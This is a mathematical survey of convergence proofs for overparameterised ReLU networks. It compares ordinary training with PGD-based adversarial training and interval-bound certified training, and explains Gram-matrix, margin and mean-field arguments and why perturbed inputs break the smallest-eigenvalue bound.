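# Convergence proofs for ordinary and adversarially robust training of overparameterised neural networks

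## What ordinary, adversarial and certified training minimise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error. Since 2018 researchers have proved that gradient descent drives the loss on the training examples to zero when the network has far more weights than examples. Such a network can still fail on an input that differs from a training example by less than a person would notice. Adversarial training and certified training aim to remove these failures by making the network correct on all inputs close to each training example. Whether the convergence proofs extend to these methods depends first on what each one minimises.

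### The network and its training

Most of the proofs start from a network with one hidden layer and a single output. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(0,\,w_r^\top x).$$

A network of width $m$ has $m$ hidden neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) draws each neuron's input weights $w_r$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and its output weight $a_r$ at random from $+1$ and $-1$, then trains only the input weights, collectively written $W$. In these theorems, "overparameterised" means that $m$ exceeds a stated bound.

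For $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the training loss $L(W)$ is the average of $\ell(f(W,x_i),y_i)$. The function $\ell$ may be the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ or, for labels $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which shrinks as the output moves further onto the correct side of zero. Gradient descent repeats the update $W\leftarrow W-\alpha\nabla L(W)$ with step size $\alpha$. Gradient flow, $dW/dt=-\nabla L(W)$, is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. It is easier to analyse because the weights move along a continuous path.

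It was unclear why this should reach zero loss. Optimisation theory gives strong guarantees for convex losses. A convex loss, evaluated midway between any two settings of the weights, never exceeds the average of its values at those settings. The loss of a ReLU network can be non-convex even at width two. Take one-dimensional inputs and $a_1=a_2=1$. The weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both give the function $|x|/\sqrt2$, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives zero everywhere. If the labels are $|x|/\sqrt2$, the loss is therefore zero at both settings and positive at the midpoint. The ReLU also puts kinks in the loss, where no gradient exists. For such losses, Du and colleagues knew only of proofs that training approaches a stationary point, which need not be a minimum.

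In practice, gradient descent still reached zero training loss. It did so even in a 2016 experiment, cited by Du and colleagues, that replaced the true labels with random ones, so orderly data cannot explain the result. The network's size explains why weights that fit the data perfectly exist, but not why gradient descent finds them from a random start. Du and colleagues proved that it does, with high probability, if $m$ is large enough and no two inputs are parallel. Under gradient flow, the squared error then falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$, where the positive number $\lambda_0$ comes from a kernel, a table of similarities between the training inputs.

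### Three losses in order

Robust training replaces each example with a ball, the set of all inputs within a radius $\rho$ of it. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, measure the radius as ordinary Euclidean distance. Experimental work more often limits the change in each coordinate separately, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) do in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With either distance there are three losses to compare:

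$$\text{clean:}\quad L(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(W,x_i),y_i\big)$$

$$\text{robust:}\quad L_\rho(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\rho}\ell\big(f(W,x'),y_i\big)$$

$$\text{certified:}\quad \overline L_\rho(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{l_i\le z\le u_i}\ell(z,y_i)$$

In the last line, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are provable lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the ball around $x_i$. They usually come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer.

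The losses satisfy $L\le L_\rho\le\overline L_\rho$ because they maximise the same $\ell$ over successively larger sets: the single output at $x_i$, all outputs on the ball, and every number between the limits. A small certified loss therefore implies a small robust loss, and a small robust loss implies a small ordinary loss, but neither converse holds. When $\rho=0$, the ball is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

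Two training points on a line are enough to pull the three apart. Put one at $x=-1$ with label $-1$ and the other at $x=1$ with label $1$, and let $\rho=\tfrac12$, so that the perturbation intervals are $[-1.5,-0.5]$ and $[0.5,1.5]$. The sign of the function is the predicted class. Consider

$$A(x)=-1+4\max(0,\,x-\tfrac12).$$

It equals $-1$ at the first point and $1$ at the second, a perfect fit. But it crosses zero at $0.75$, so it misclassifies every input from $0.5$ up to $0.75$, all of them within the interval around the second point. Mądry and colleagues draw the same situation in the plane, where a straight line separates the training points and yet cuts through the squares around them; a boundary that clears the squares has to bend. On the line, a second neuron repairs the fault. The function $B(x)=-1+2\max(0,x+\tfrac12)-2\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$ is exactly $-1$ on the whole left interval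 and exactly $1$ on the right one. The straight line $C(x)=x$ gets the class right on both intervals too, though its values stray from the labels by up to a half. With the squared loss:

| Function | Clean loss | Robust loss | Certified loss (interval bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The row for $B$ may look odd because $B$ is as robust as a function can be. On the right interval, its first neuron adds between 2 and 4 and its second subtracts between 0 and 2. Interval bounds combine the smallest addition with the largest subtraction, giving $-1+2-2=-1$, the wrong class, even though no single input produces both extremes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, stress this property because proofs about adversarial training use a concrete perturbed input,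 and interval bounds generally do not correspond to one.

Although interval bounds are loose, the best certified training methods are still based on them, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Several leading methods now minimise a mixture of the certified loss and the loss under an attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call such mixtures unsound because their value can be lower than the robust loss, so proving robustness requires a separate verification step after training. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues applies to the certified loss alone.

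### The attack inside adversarial training

Of the three, the robust loss is the one a user cares about, and it is also the one that nobody can compute efficiently. Finding the worst input in a ball exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues recall, which means that every known exact method can take exponential time on bad cases. Adversarial training settles for an attack algorithm that looks for a bad input and may miss the worst. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version of Mądry and colleagues it starts at a random point $x'$ of the ball and repeats

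$$x'\leftarrow\Pi\big(x'+\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\ell(f(W,x'),y)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the attack's own step size. Every coordinate moves by $\beta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any coordinate that has left the ball. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven such steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run to 255. A single step of full size $\rho$ from the unperturbed input is the older fast gradient sign method.

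Gradient descent then updates the weights as if the attacked inputs were ordinary data, without accounting for how those inputs depend on the weights. The loss at the attacked inputs is at most the robust loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the robust loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound.

The inner maximisation adds a second difficulty to non-convexity. It is hard to solve because the loss is not concave in the input, and its solution changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update by Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima, but acknowledged that ReLU networks and approximate attacks fall outside its assumptions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample in which following the negative gradient increases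 the robust loss at any step size, even when the gradient is computed at an optimal perturbation.

A tie between two perturbations is enough to cause this. Suppose one perturbation of an example has loss $w_1+2w_2$ and another has loss $w_1-2w_2$, up to a common constant, and both weights start at zero. A gradient step on the first loss moves the weights to $(-\alpha,-2\alpha)$. The first loss drops by $5\alpha$, but the second rises by $3\alpha$, and so does the maximum of the two. Lowering $w_1$ alone would have reduced both losses.

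Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that the attack algorithm can also make the training loss discontinuous in the weights. A tiny change in the weights can make the attack jump to a different perturbation. In Mądry and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the loss on attacked training images still falls steadily, and a convergence theorem for adversarial training has to explain why.

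### What "training converges" can mean

Researchers have proved convergence for several different quantities, and the differences matter when one compares theorems.

One distinction is between loss and classification error. The line $C$ above makes no classification errors on either interval but still has a robust loss of 1/8. The logistic loss is positive at any finite weights, even when the classification error is zero. An example's logistic loss is below $\log2$ exactly when its prediction has the right sign, so an average loss below $(\log2)/n$ guarantees zero error. Wang and colleagues state their theorem on certified training in terms of error, and they count an example as correct only when its interval bounds prove that it is. Du and colleagues instead bound the squared loss.

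Their bound also holds at every time $t$, so it covers the final weights. The guarantees of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues for adversarial training are weaker here because they bound only the smallest loss seen during $T$ steps. To use such a result, one has to record the loss at every step and go back to the best weights, because the last ones may be worse. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. Feng and Paudice study a linear classifier, with no hidden layer, under gradient descent with a large constant step. They prove that on some datasets the robust loss goes up infinitely often, whereas earlier work on the clean loss had found a steady decrease after a finite time.

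The largest gap is probably between the attack used in training and the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss *under the training attack* falls to the target $\varepsilon$, and their theorem does not require that attack to be strong. Gao and colleagues define an attack broadly enough to include one that returns every input unchanged, and for that attack the conclusion covers only clean loss. They remark that a stronger attack in training gives a stronger guarantee.

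A network's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. One of the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not find much worse inputs. Such inputs can still exist. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small network classifies correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, although exhaustive search finds a perturbation of the same size that makes the network classify it as a two. Only an upper bound on the robust loss, or on the certified loss, which is at least as large, rules out such a case.

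Every loss defined above is an average over the $n$ training examples, so a theorem about minimising it does not establish how well the network performs on new inputs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the network's errors throughout training. The error on attacked test images reached its minimum of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) contains a theoretical counterpart for very wide networks in the kernel approximation, where stopping early gives the best attainable rate, while fitting the training data to convergence can make the adversarial risk on new inputs grow without limit.

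## How convergence is proved for ordinary training

The squared loss of a ReLU network is non-convex in the weights but quadratic in the network's $n$ predictions on the training inputs. Du and colleagues therefore track the predictions rather than the weights during training. They sum the losses over the examples, whereas the previous section averaged them. Averaging slows gradient flow by a factor of $n$ and allows a step size $n$ times larger, but the argument is otherwise the same.

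### Predictions and the Gram matrix

Write $u_i(t)=f(W(t),x_i)$ for the prediction on example $i$ at time $t$, and let the vectors $u(t)$ and $y$ hold all the predictions and labels. Call a neuron active at an input if its weighted sum there is not negative. Gradient flow moves each neuron in response to the errors at every input where it is active, so correcting the prediction on $x_j$ also shifts the prediction on $x_i$. The size of the shift is the inner product of the network's weight gradients at the two inputs. By the chain rule,

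$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u(t)),\qquad H_{ij}(t)=x_i^\top x_j\cdot\frac{\#\{r:\ w_r(t)^\top x_i\ge0,\ w_r(t)^\top x_j\ge0\}}{m}.$$

$H(t)$ is a Gram matrix, a table of inner products. Its entry for two inputs is their inner product multiplied by the fraction of neurons active on both. The equation holds at any width, and the weights affect it only by determining which neurons are active on which inputs.

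The squared error then obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2=-2(y-u)^\top H(t)(y-u)\le-2\lambda_{\min}(H(t))\,\|y-u\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number, the error shrinks exponentially and the non-convexity in the weights does no harm. The rest of the proof serves to keep the eigenvalue up.

### The smallest eigenvalue

At a random start, each entry of $H(0)$ is an average over $m$ independent neurons. As $m$ grows, the matrix approaches

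$$H^\infty_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j\;\Pr\big(w^\top x_i\ge0,\ w^\top x_j\ge0\big),$$

with $w$ a standard Gaussian vector. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the network, the inner product of its gradients at two inputs, in the limit of infinite width. The number $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$.

For two inputs of unit length, $\lambda_0$ depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. A random neuron is active at both inputs with probability $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. The diagonal entries of $H^\infty$ are $\tfrac12$ and the off-diagonal entry is $k=\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$, so the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12+k$ and $\tfrac12-k$, and $\lambda_0$ is the smaller of the two. At 60 degrees, $k$ is $\tfrac16$ and $\lambda_0$ is $\tfrac13$. At 10 degrees $\lambda_0$ is about 0.035, and at 1 degree about 0.003. For small angles $\lambda_0$ is roughly $\theta/(2\pi)$, or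 about $s/(2\pi)$, where $s$ is the distance between the points.

The larger eigenvalue belongs to the sum of the two predictions and the smaller one to their difference. Gradient descent therefore moves the predictions on two similar inputs up or down together quickly, but pulls them apart slowly. This hardly matters if the inputs have the same label, but if the labels are opposite, nearly all the error may lie in their difference, where it shrinks slowly.

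Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ whenever no two of the $n$ inputs are parallel. For each input $x$, they define $\phi_x(w)$ to be $x$ where $w^\top x\ge0$ and zero elsewhere. $H^\infty_{ij}$ is the average inner product of $\phi_{x_i}$ and $\phi_{x_j}$, so $\lambda_0$ can be zero only if some combination $\sum_ic_i\phi_{x_i}$ with coefficients not all zero is zero almost everywhere. Each $\phi_{x_i}$ jumps by $x_i$ across the hyperplane $w^\top x_i=0$ and is constant on either side of it. If no two inputs are parallel, each hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others, and crossing hyperplane $i$ at such a point changes the sum by $c_ix_i$. A sum that is zero almost everywhere cannot jump, so $c_i=0$ for every $i$.

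This argument doesn't give the size of $\lambda_0$. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, quote a lower bound by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, which is $\lambda_0\ge s/(100n^2)$ if the inputs are unit vectors at least $s$ away from each other and from each other's negatives.

### Small movements and a stable matrix

A width of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(n/p)$ is enough to make $\lambda_{\min}(H(0))\ge\tfrac34\lambda_0$ with probability at least $1-p$. Training changes the weights, but $H$ changes only when a neuron switches on or off at a training input. Suppose no neuron has moved further than $R$ from its starting weights. Neuron $r$ can have switched at $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)^\top x_i|<R$. Since $w_r(0)^\top x_i$ is a standard Gaussian, this happens with probability at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

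The expected change in each entry of $H$ is therefore at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor $1/p$ with probability at most $p$, turns this into a bound on all $n^2$ entries together:

$$\|H-H(0)\|\le\frac{4n^2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,p}.$$

With $R=c\,p\lambda_0/n^2$ for a small constant $c$, the change is less than $\lambda_0/4$ and the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$. As long as that holds, $\|y-u(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|y-u(0)\|^2$.

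The shrinking error in turn limits how far the neurons can go. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the network's output keeps the speed of each neuron below $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|y-u(t)\|$. Integrating this speed over all time, with the exponential bound on the error, gives a total movement of at most

$$R'=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

(Du and colleagues leave out the 2, which affects only constants.)

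The eigenvalue bound assumes that the neurons move little, and the movement bound assumes that the eigenvalue is large. Both hold for all time if $R'<R$. If some neuron reached distance $R$, there would be a first moment at which this happened. Up to that moment the eigenvalue would have been above $\lambda_0/2$, so the neuron would have moved at most $R'$, which contradicts its having reached $R$.

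The width bound is the condition $R'<R$ solved for $m$, which gives $m$ of order $n^5\|y-u(0)\|^2/(\lambda_0^4p^2)$. The initial squared error is of order $n/p$ with probability at least $1-p$. Hence

$$m=\Omega\!\left(\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,p^3}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". For two inputs, the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ is 81 at 60 degrees and about $1.5\times10^{10}$ at 1 degree. The target loss $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the bound. In the proof closest to theirs, by Li and Liang, the width had to grow with $1/\varepsilon$, so no finite network was guaranteed to reach zero loss.

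Gradient descent with a finite step size needs one more piece of care, because neurons can switch in the middle of a step. Du and colleagues set aside the neurons that start close enough to a boundary to switch, and show that they are too few to spoil the decrease. Each step also adds an error of up to $\alpha^2n^2\|y-u\|^2$, which has to stay well below the gain of about $\alpha\lambda_0\|y-u\|^2$. This forces $\alpha$ to be of order $\lambda_0/n^2$. At the same width as before, the result after $k$ steps is

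$$\|y-u(k)\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k\|y-u(0)\|^2.$$

The loss falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step, so it reaches $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, with a constant that grows like $n^2/\lambda_0^2$. Training the output weights as well adds to $H$ a second Gram matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot slow the decrease. The width bound then grows only by a logarithmic factor.

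Du and colleagues also ran gradient descent on 1,000 random points of the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. In wider networks the loss fell faster, a smaller share of neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller, as the proof predicts. This test is easy because random points in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so $\lambda_0$ is far from zero.

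### Narrower networks under a margin assumption

The obvious extensions were to more layers and less width. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) covers ReLU networks of any depth, assuming only that any two training inputs lie at least $s$ apart. With a width polynomial in $n$, $1/s$ and the number of layers, gradient descent reaches loss $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that is polynomial in the same quantities, times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In a deep network, later layers could amplify a small change in an early one. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that random ReLU layers do not amplify or shrink signals exponentially, so the required width does not grow exponentially with depth. The loss is then almost convex around the random starting weights. They concede that their polynomials are large and may not apply to practical networks,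 and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) give such a polynomial explicitly in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* Their width bound grows as $n^{12}$ times the 22nd power of the number of layers when the inputs are assumed only to be distinct. Under the same assumption, the bound of Du and colleagues for shallow networks is little better, since substituting $\lambda_0\ge s/(100n^2)$ into it gives a width of order $n^{14}/(s^4p^3)$.

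These bounds are so large partly because they have to cover every possible labelling. $\lambda_0$ depends on the inputs alone, and two close inputs make it small even if they share a label. Ji and Telgarsky replace it by a margin that depends on the labels too. Near the starting weights,

$$f(W,x)\approx f(W(0),x)+\langle\nabla f(W(0),x),\,W-W(0)\rangle,$$

which is a linear classifier whose features are the gradients at the start. For classification it is enough that some such classifier separates the two classes; it need not reproduce arbitrary numbers. In the limit of infinite width, they assume a function $v$ that assigns to each possible starting weight vector $z$ a direction $v(z)$ of length at most 1, with

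$$y_i\,\mathbb E_z\big[\mathbf 1\{z^\top x_i>0\}\,v(z)^\top x_i\big]\ge\mu>0\quad\text{for every }i.$$

Here $z$ is standard Gaussian and $\mu$ is the margin. A neuron that starts at $z$ should move along $v(z)$, or against it if its output weight is negative. This movement helps every training example by a definite amount. For two unit inputs 1 degree apart, the largest possible $\mu$ is about 0.5 if they share a label and about 0.007 if their labels differ, whereas $\lambda_0$ is 0.003 in both cases.

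For the logistic loss, now averaged over the examples, and with $\Lambda=\sqrt{2\log(4n/p)}+\log(4/\varepsilon)$, Ji and Telgarsky prove that

$$m\ge\frac{65536\,\Lambda^2}{\mu^8}\quad\text{and}\quad T=\Big\lceil\frac{32\,\Lambda^2}{\mu^2\alpha\,\varepsilon}\Big\rceil$$

are a sufficient width and number of steps, for any constant step size $\alpha\le1$. With probability at least $1-3p$, the average loss over the $T$ steps is then at most $\varepsilon$. The width is polylogarithmic in $n$, $1/p$ and $1/\varepsilon$, meaning that it grows only as a power of their logarithms.

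Their proof does not follow a Gram matrix. It compares the weights $W_t$ after $t$ steps with one fixed set of weights $\overline W$, which lies at most $4\Lambda/\mu$ from the start in the directions that $v$ prescribes:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}L(W_t)\le\frac{\|W_0-\overline W\|^2}{\alpha T}+\frac2T\sum_{t<T}L^{(t)}(\overline W).$$

$L^{(t)}$ is the loss of the network linearised at $W_t$. The chosen $T$ makes the first term at most $\varepsilon/2$. For the second term, $\overline W$ needs a linearised loss below $\varepsilon/4$ at every step. The logistic loss decays exponentially as the output moves further onto the correct side, so outputs of size about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough, and $\overline W$ can lie correspondingly close to the initial weights. Each neuron moves by at most $16\Lambda/(\mu^2\sqrt m)$ during training, so a width that grows with $\Lambda^2$ keeps the linearisation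 accurate.

For the narrower network, the number of steps required grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The guarantee also applies to an average over the steps rather than to the final weights.

How much the width falls depends on $\mu$. If no inputs are parallel, $\mu$ is positive, but the general lower bound is only $s/(100n^3)$. Ji and Telgarsky show that with random labels, the kernel margin, which $\mu$ cannot exceed, is below $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. Since $\mu$ enters the bound to the eighth power, the required width then grows at least as fast as $n^4$, and the saving over older bounds is much smaller. The polylogarithmic theorems are about data in which the inputs predict the labels, whereas the 2018 theorem was meant to explain why networks fit random labels.

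Their example of such data is noisy 2-XOR. Each input has $d$ coordinates. Exactly one of the first two is non-zero, and the label depends on which one; the others are random signs. No linear classifier can separate the classes. Ji and Telgarsky construct a $v$ with margin at least $1/(60d)$. The data set can have up to $2^d$ points, so $1/\mu$ is of order $\log n$. They also show that this style of proof cannot avoid some polynomial dependence on $1/\mu$. If $d\ge20$ and the network has at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, then with probability one half the gradients at a random start fail to separate even four suitably chosen points. A network that narrow may still learn the task, but one cannot explain how by linearising it at the start.

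Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on a scaling property that holds only when a single layer is trained. Chen and colleagues use a different argument to show that polylogarithmic width is enough for deep networks. Their benchmark is the smallest training loss among linearised networks whose weights lie within $R/\sqrt m$ of their initial values. Gradient descent comes within a factor of three of this benchmark when the width is a polynomial in $R$ and the number of layers, multiplied by $\log^{4/3}(n/p)$. The proof tolerates a constant linearisation error, whereas earlier proofs needed the error to be close to zero. It also allows the benchmark network to misclassify a small share of the examples.

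| Theorem | Hidden layers | Condition on the data | Width, up to constants | Steps, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one | no parallel inputs | $n^6/(\lambda_0^4p^3)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | many | inputs at least $s$ apart | polynomial in $n$, $1/s$ and depth | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | one | margin $\mu$ | $(\log(n/p)+\log^2(1/\varepsilon))/\mu^8$ | $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |
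| Chen and colleagues | many | constant margin on most examples | polylogarithmic in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, polynomial in depth | $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |

Recent work within this framework has mostly made smaller gains. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations. Its proof controls the matrix of gradients directly instead of its Gram matrix, which removes one factor proportional to $1/\lambda_0$ from the width condition. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves the best possible error rates on new inputs for deep ReLU networks, but still assumes a width polynomial in $n$, $d$ and the depth.

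### Fixed features and the mean-field alternative

In all these proofs, each neuron moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, so neurons move less in wider networks. In the infinite-width limit, the features stay as they were randomly initialised, and training only learns how to combine them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls this the "lazy" regime. The objection is that the hidden neurons of practical networks do learn features, by coming to respond to patterns in the data. A convergence proof that rules this out may therefore be correct without explaining why practical networks succeed.

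The restriction measurably limits learning. Wei and colleagues proved that any classifier built on the fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ training examples on noisy 2-XOR, a lower bound that Ji and Telgarsky cite and match. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point to a follow-up result that no kernel method can provably achieve, for three-layer residual networks, which have shortcut connections around their layers. Ji and Telgarsky leave open whether gradient descent learns something beyond the kernel once the weights have moved far enough.

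Much depends on the factor in front of the network's output. With $1/\sqrt m$, shifting each of the $m$ neurons by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a coordinated way changes the output by a constant amount. If the factor is $1/m$, the same change in output requires every neuron to move a constant distance, however wide the network is. This is the mean-field scaling. As $m$ grows, the network becomes an average over a probability distribution $P$ of neurons,

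$$f(x)=\int a\,\max(0,w^\top x)\,dP(a,w),$$

and training becomes a flow of that distribution, during which neurons can turn towards useful directions. The output is linear in $P$, so the squared loss is convex in $P$ even though it is not convex in the weights. Convexity alone does not settle the matter, because gradient descent moves neurons about and cannot mix distributions freely.

Several groups nevertheless proved in 2018 that the flow can reach a global minimum (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025, *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*). Those proofs need infinitely many neurons. Du and colleagues add that the proof using optimal transport treated ReLU networks only formally. The mean-field limit thus answers the objection about features but gives up the finite width bound that made the Gram-matrix proofs attractive. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026, *There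 Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*) treat lazy and feature-learning ("rich") training as two of the simplifying limits that current theory relies on.

Some recent theorems cover finite networks outside the lazy regime, each for a special case. Dana and colleagues use the mean-field factor $1/m$, train both layers by gradient flow and allow initial weights of any scale. Their proof requires only $4\log(n/p)$ neurons if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, which holds with high probability for random inputs once $d$ is of order $n^2$. The loss keeps falling as long as every example has at least one active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the example's label. A random neuron meets this condition for a given example with probability about $1/4$, so a few times $\log n$ neurons are enough to cover every example. Near-orthogonality then prevents training on one example from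 deactivating the neurons that cover another.

This is a large reduction in width, but the theorem covers only up to about $\sqrt d$ examples. It also requires each output weight to be at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. The default initialisation in PyTorch, a standard software library, almost never satisfies this condition, and Dana and colleagues construct a case in which training fails when the condition does not hold.

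Other proofs simplify the task or the network. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that two ReLU neurons learn a linear function when gradient descent trains both layers on a number of examples proportional to $d$. Without the ReLU, a width proportional to a layer dimension is enough for exponential convergence, according to *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026). *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) combines the distribution and kernel approaches for transformers, the architecture behind language models. It treats training as a flow of parameter distributions, but proves convergence only if, at the start of training, the loss is small and a kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue.

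*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) may be the most general of these results. Its proof still uses the Gram matrix but doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. The training process is gradient flow with random noise and a pull of the weights towards zero, matched so that the long-run distribution of the weights is the starting distribution reweighted by $e^{-\beta L}$, where $\beta$ is large when the noise is weak. This gives an inequality that bounds the average of any non-negative quantity during training by averages at the start. A badly conditioned Gram matrix is extremely rare among the random starting weights of a wide network, so by this inequality it remains rare throughout training, however far the weights move.

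The theorem covers deep networks of constant depth. Every activation function must be smooth, which rules out the ReLU, and the activation in the last hidden layer must also be bounded. If the initial outputs are of ordinary size, the width must be of order $\beta n/\lambda_1$ up to logarithmic factors, with $\beta$ at least of order $n/\lambda_1$. The quantity $\lambda_1$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a simpler kernel, computed from the first layer's outputs. For random inputs on a sphere, $\lambda_1$ stays above a constant, so the required width is roughly quadratic in $n$. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor set by the noise. Weaker noise lowers the floor but requires a wider network. For shallow networks, Tsipory and colleagues also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise is eventually switched off. In their experiments the network's gradients moved away from their initial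 values, so this proof, unlike those of 2018 and 2019, does not seem to require lazy training.

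## What replaces that proof when an attacker moves the inputs

The proof of Du and colleagues follows $n$ predictions at $n$ fixed inputs. In adversarial training, the network has to be correct everywhere in $n$ balls around those inputs, so the proof loses its positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. Gradient descent also works on inputs that move at every step, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to decrease steadily.

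### Perturbed copies and the smallest eigenvalue

One could try to keep the old proof by adding perturbed copies of every example on a fine grid, giving each copy its example's label, and running ordinary training. If the grid is fine enough, a network that fits the copies should also classify the points between them correctly.

The Gram matrix holds inner products of the network's weight gradients, so any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the enlarged data set give a bound on its smallest eigenvalue:

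$$\lambda_{\min}\le\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_Wf(W,x)-\nabla_Wf(W,x')\|^2.$$

Two nearby copies have nearly the same gradient, so the smallest eigenvalue is small whatever the other inputs are. The vector with entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ at these two inputs and zeros elsewhere shows this. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) gives a version with explicit constants. If two inputs lie at an angle $\theta$, the smallest eigenvalue at a random start is below $3\theta/(4\pi)+3\theta^2/8$, except with probability at most $2e^{-m/24}+2e^{-m\theta/12}$. At 1 degree this bound is about 0.0043, compared with the infinite-width value of 0.003 for two points alone.

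*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) proves that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. For $n$ random points on the sphere in three dimensions, the paper's bounds put the eigenvalue between the orders $n^{-2}$ and $n^{-1}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it goes to zero as $n$ grows.

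A finer grid makes the problem worse, because the weight gradient of a network with one hidden layer has only $md$ coordinates. With more than $md$ copies, the gradients are linearly dependent and the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is exactly zero. One cannot simply add width to compensate, because covering a ball takes a number of points exponential in $d$, and the width bound of Du and colleagues grows with the sixth power of the number of examples.

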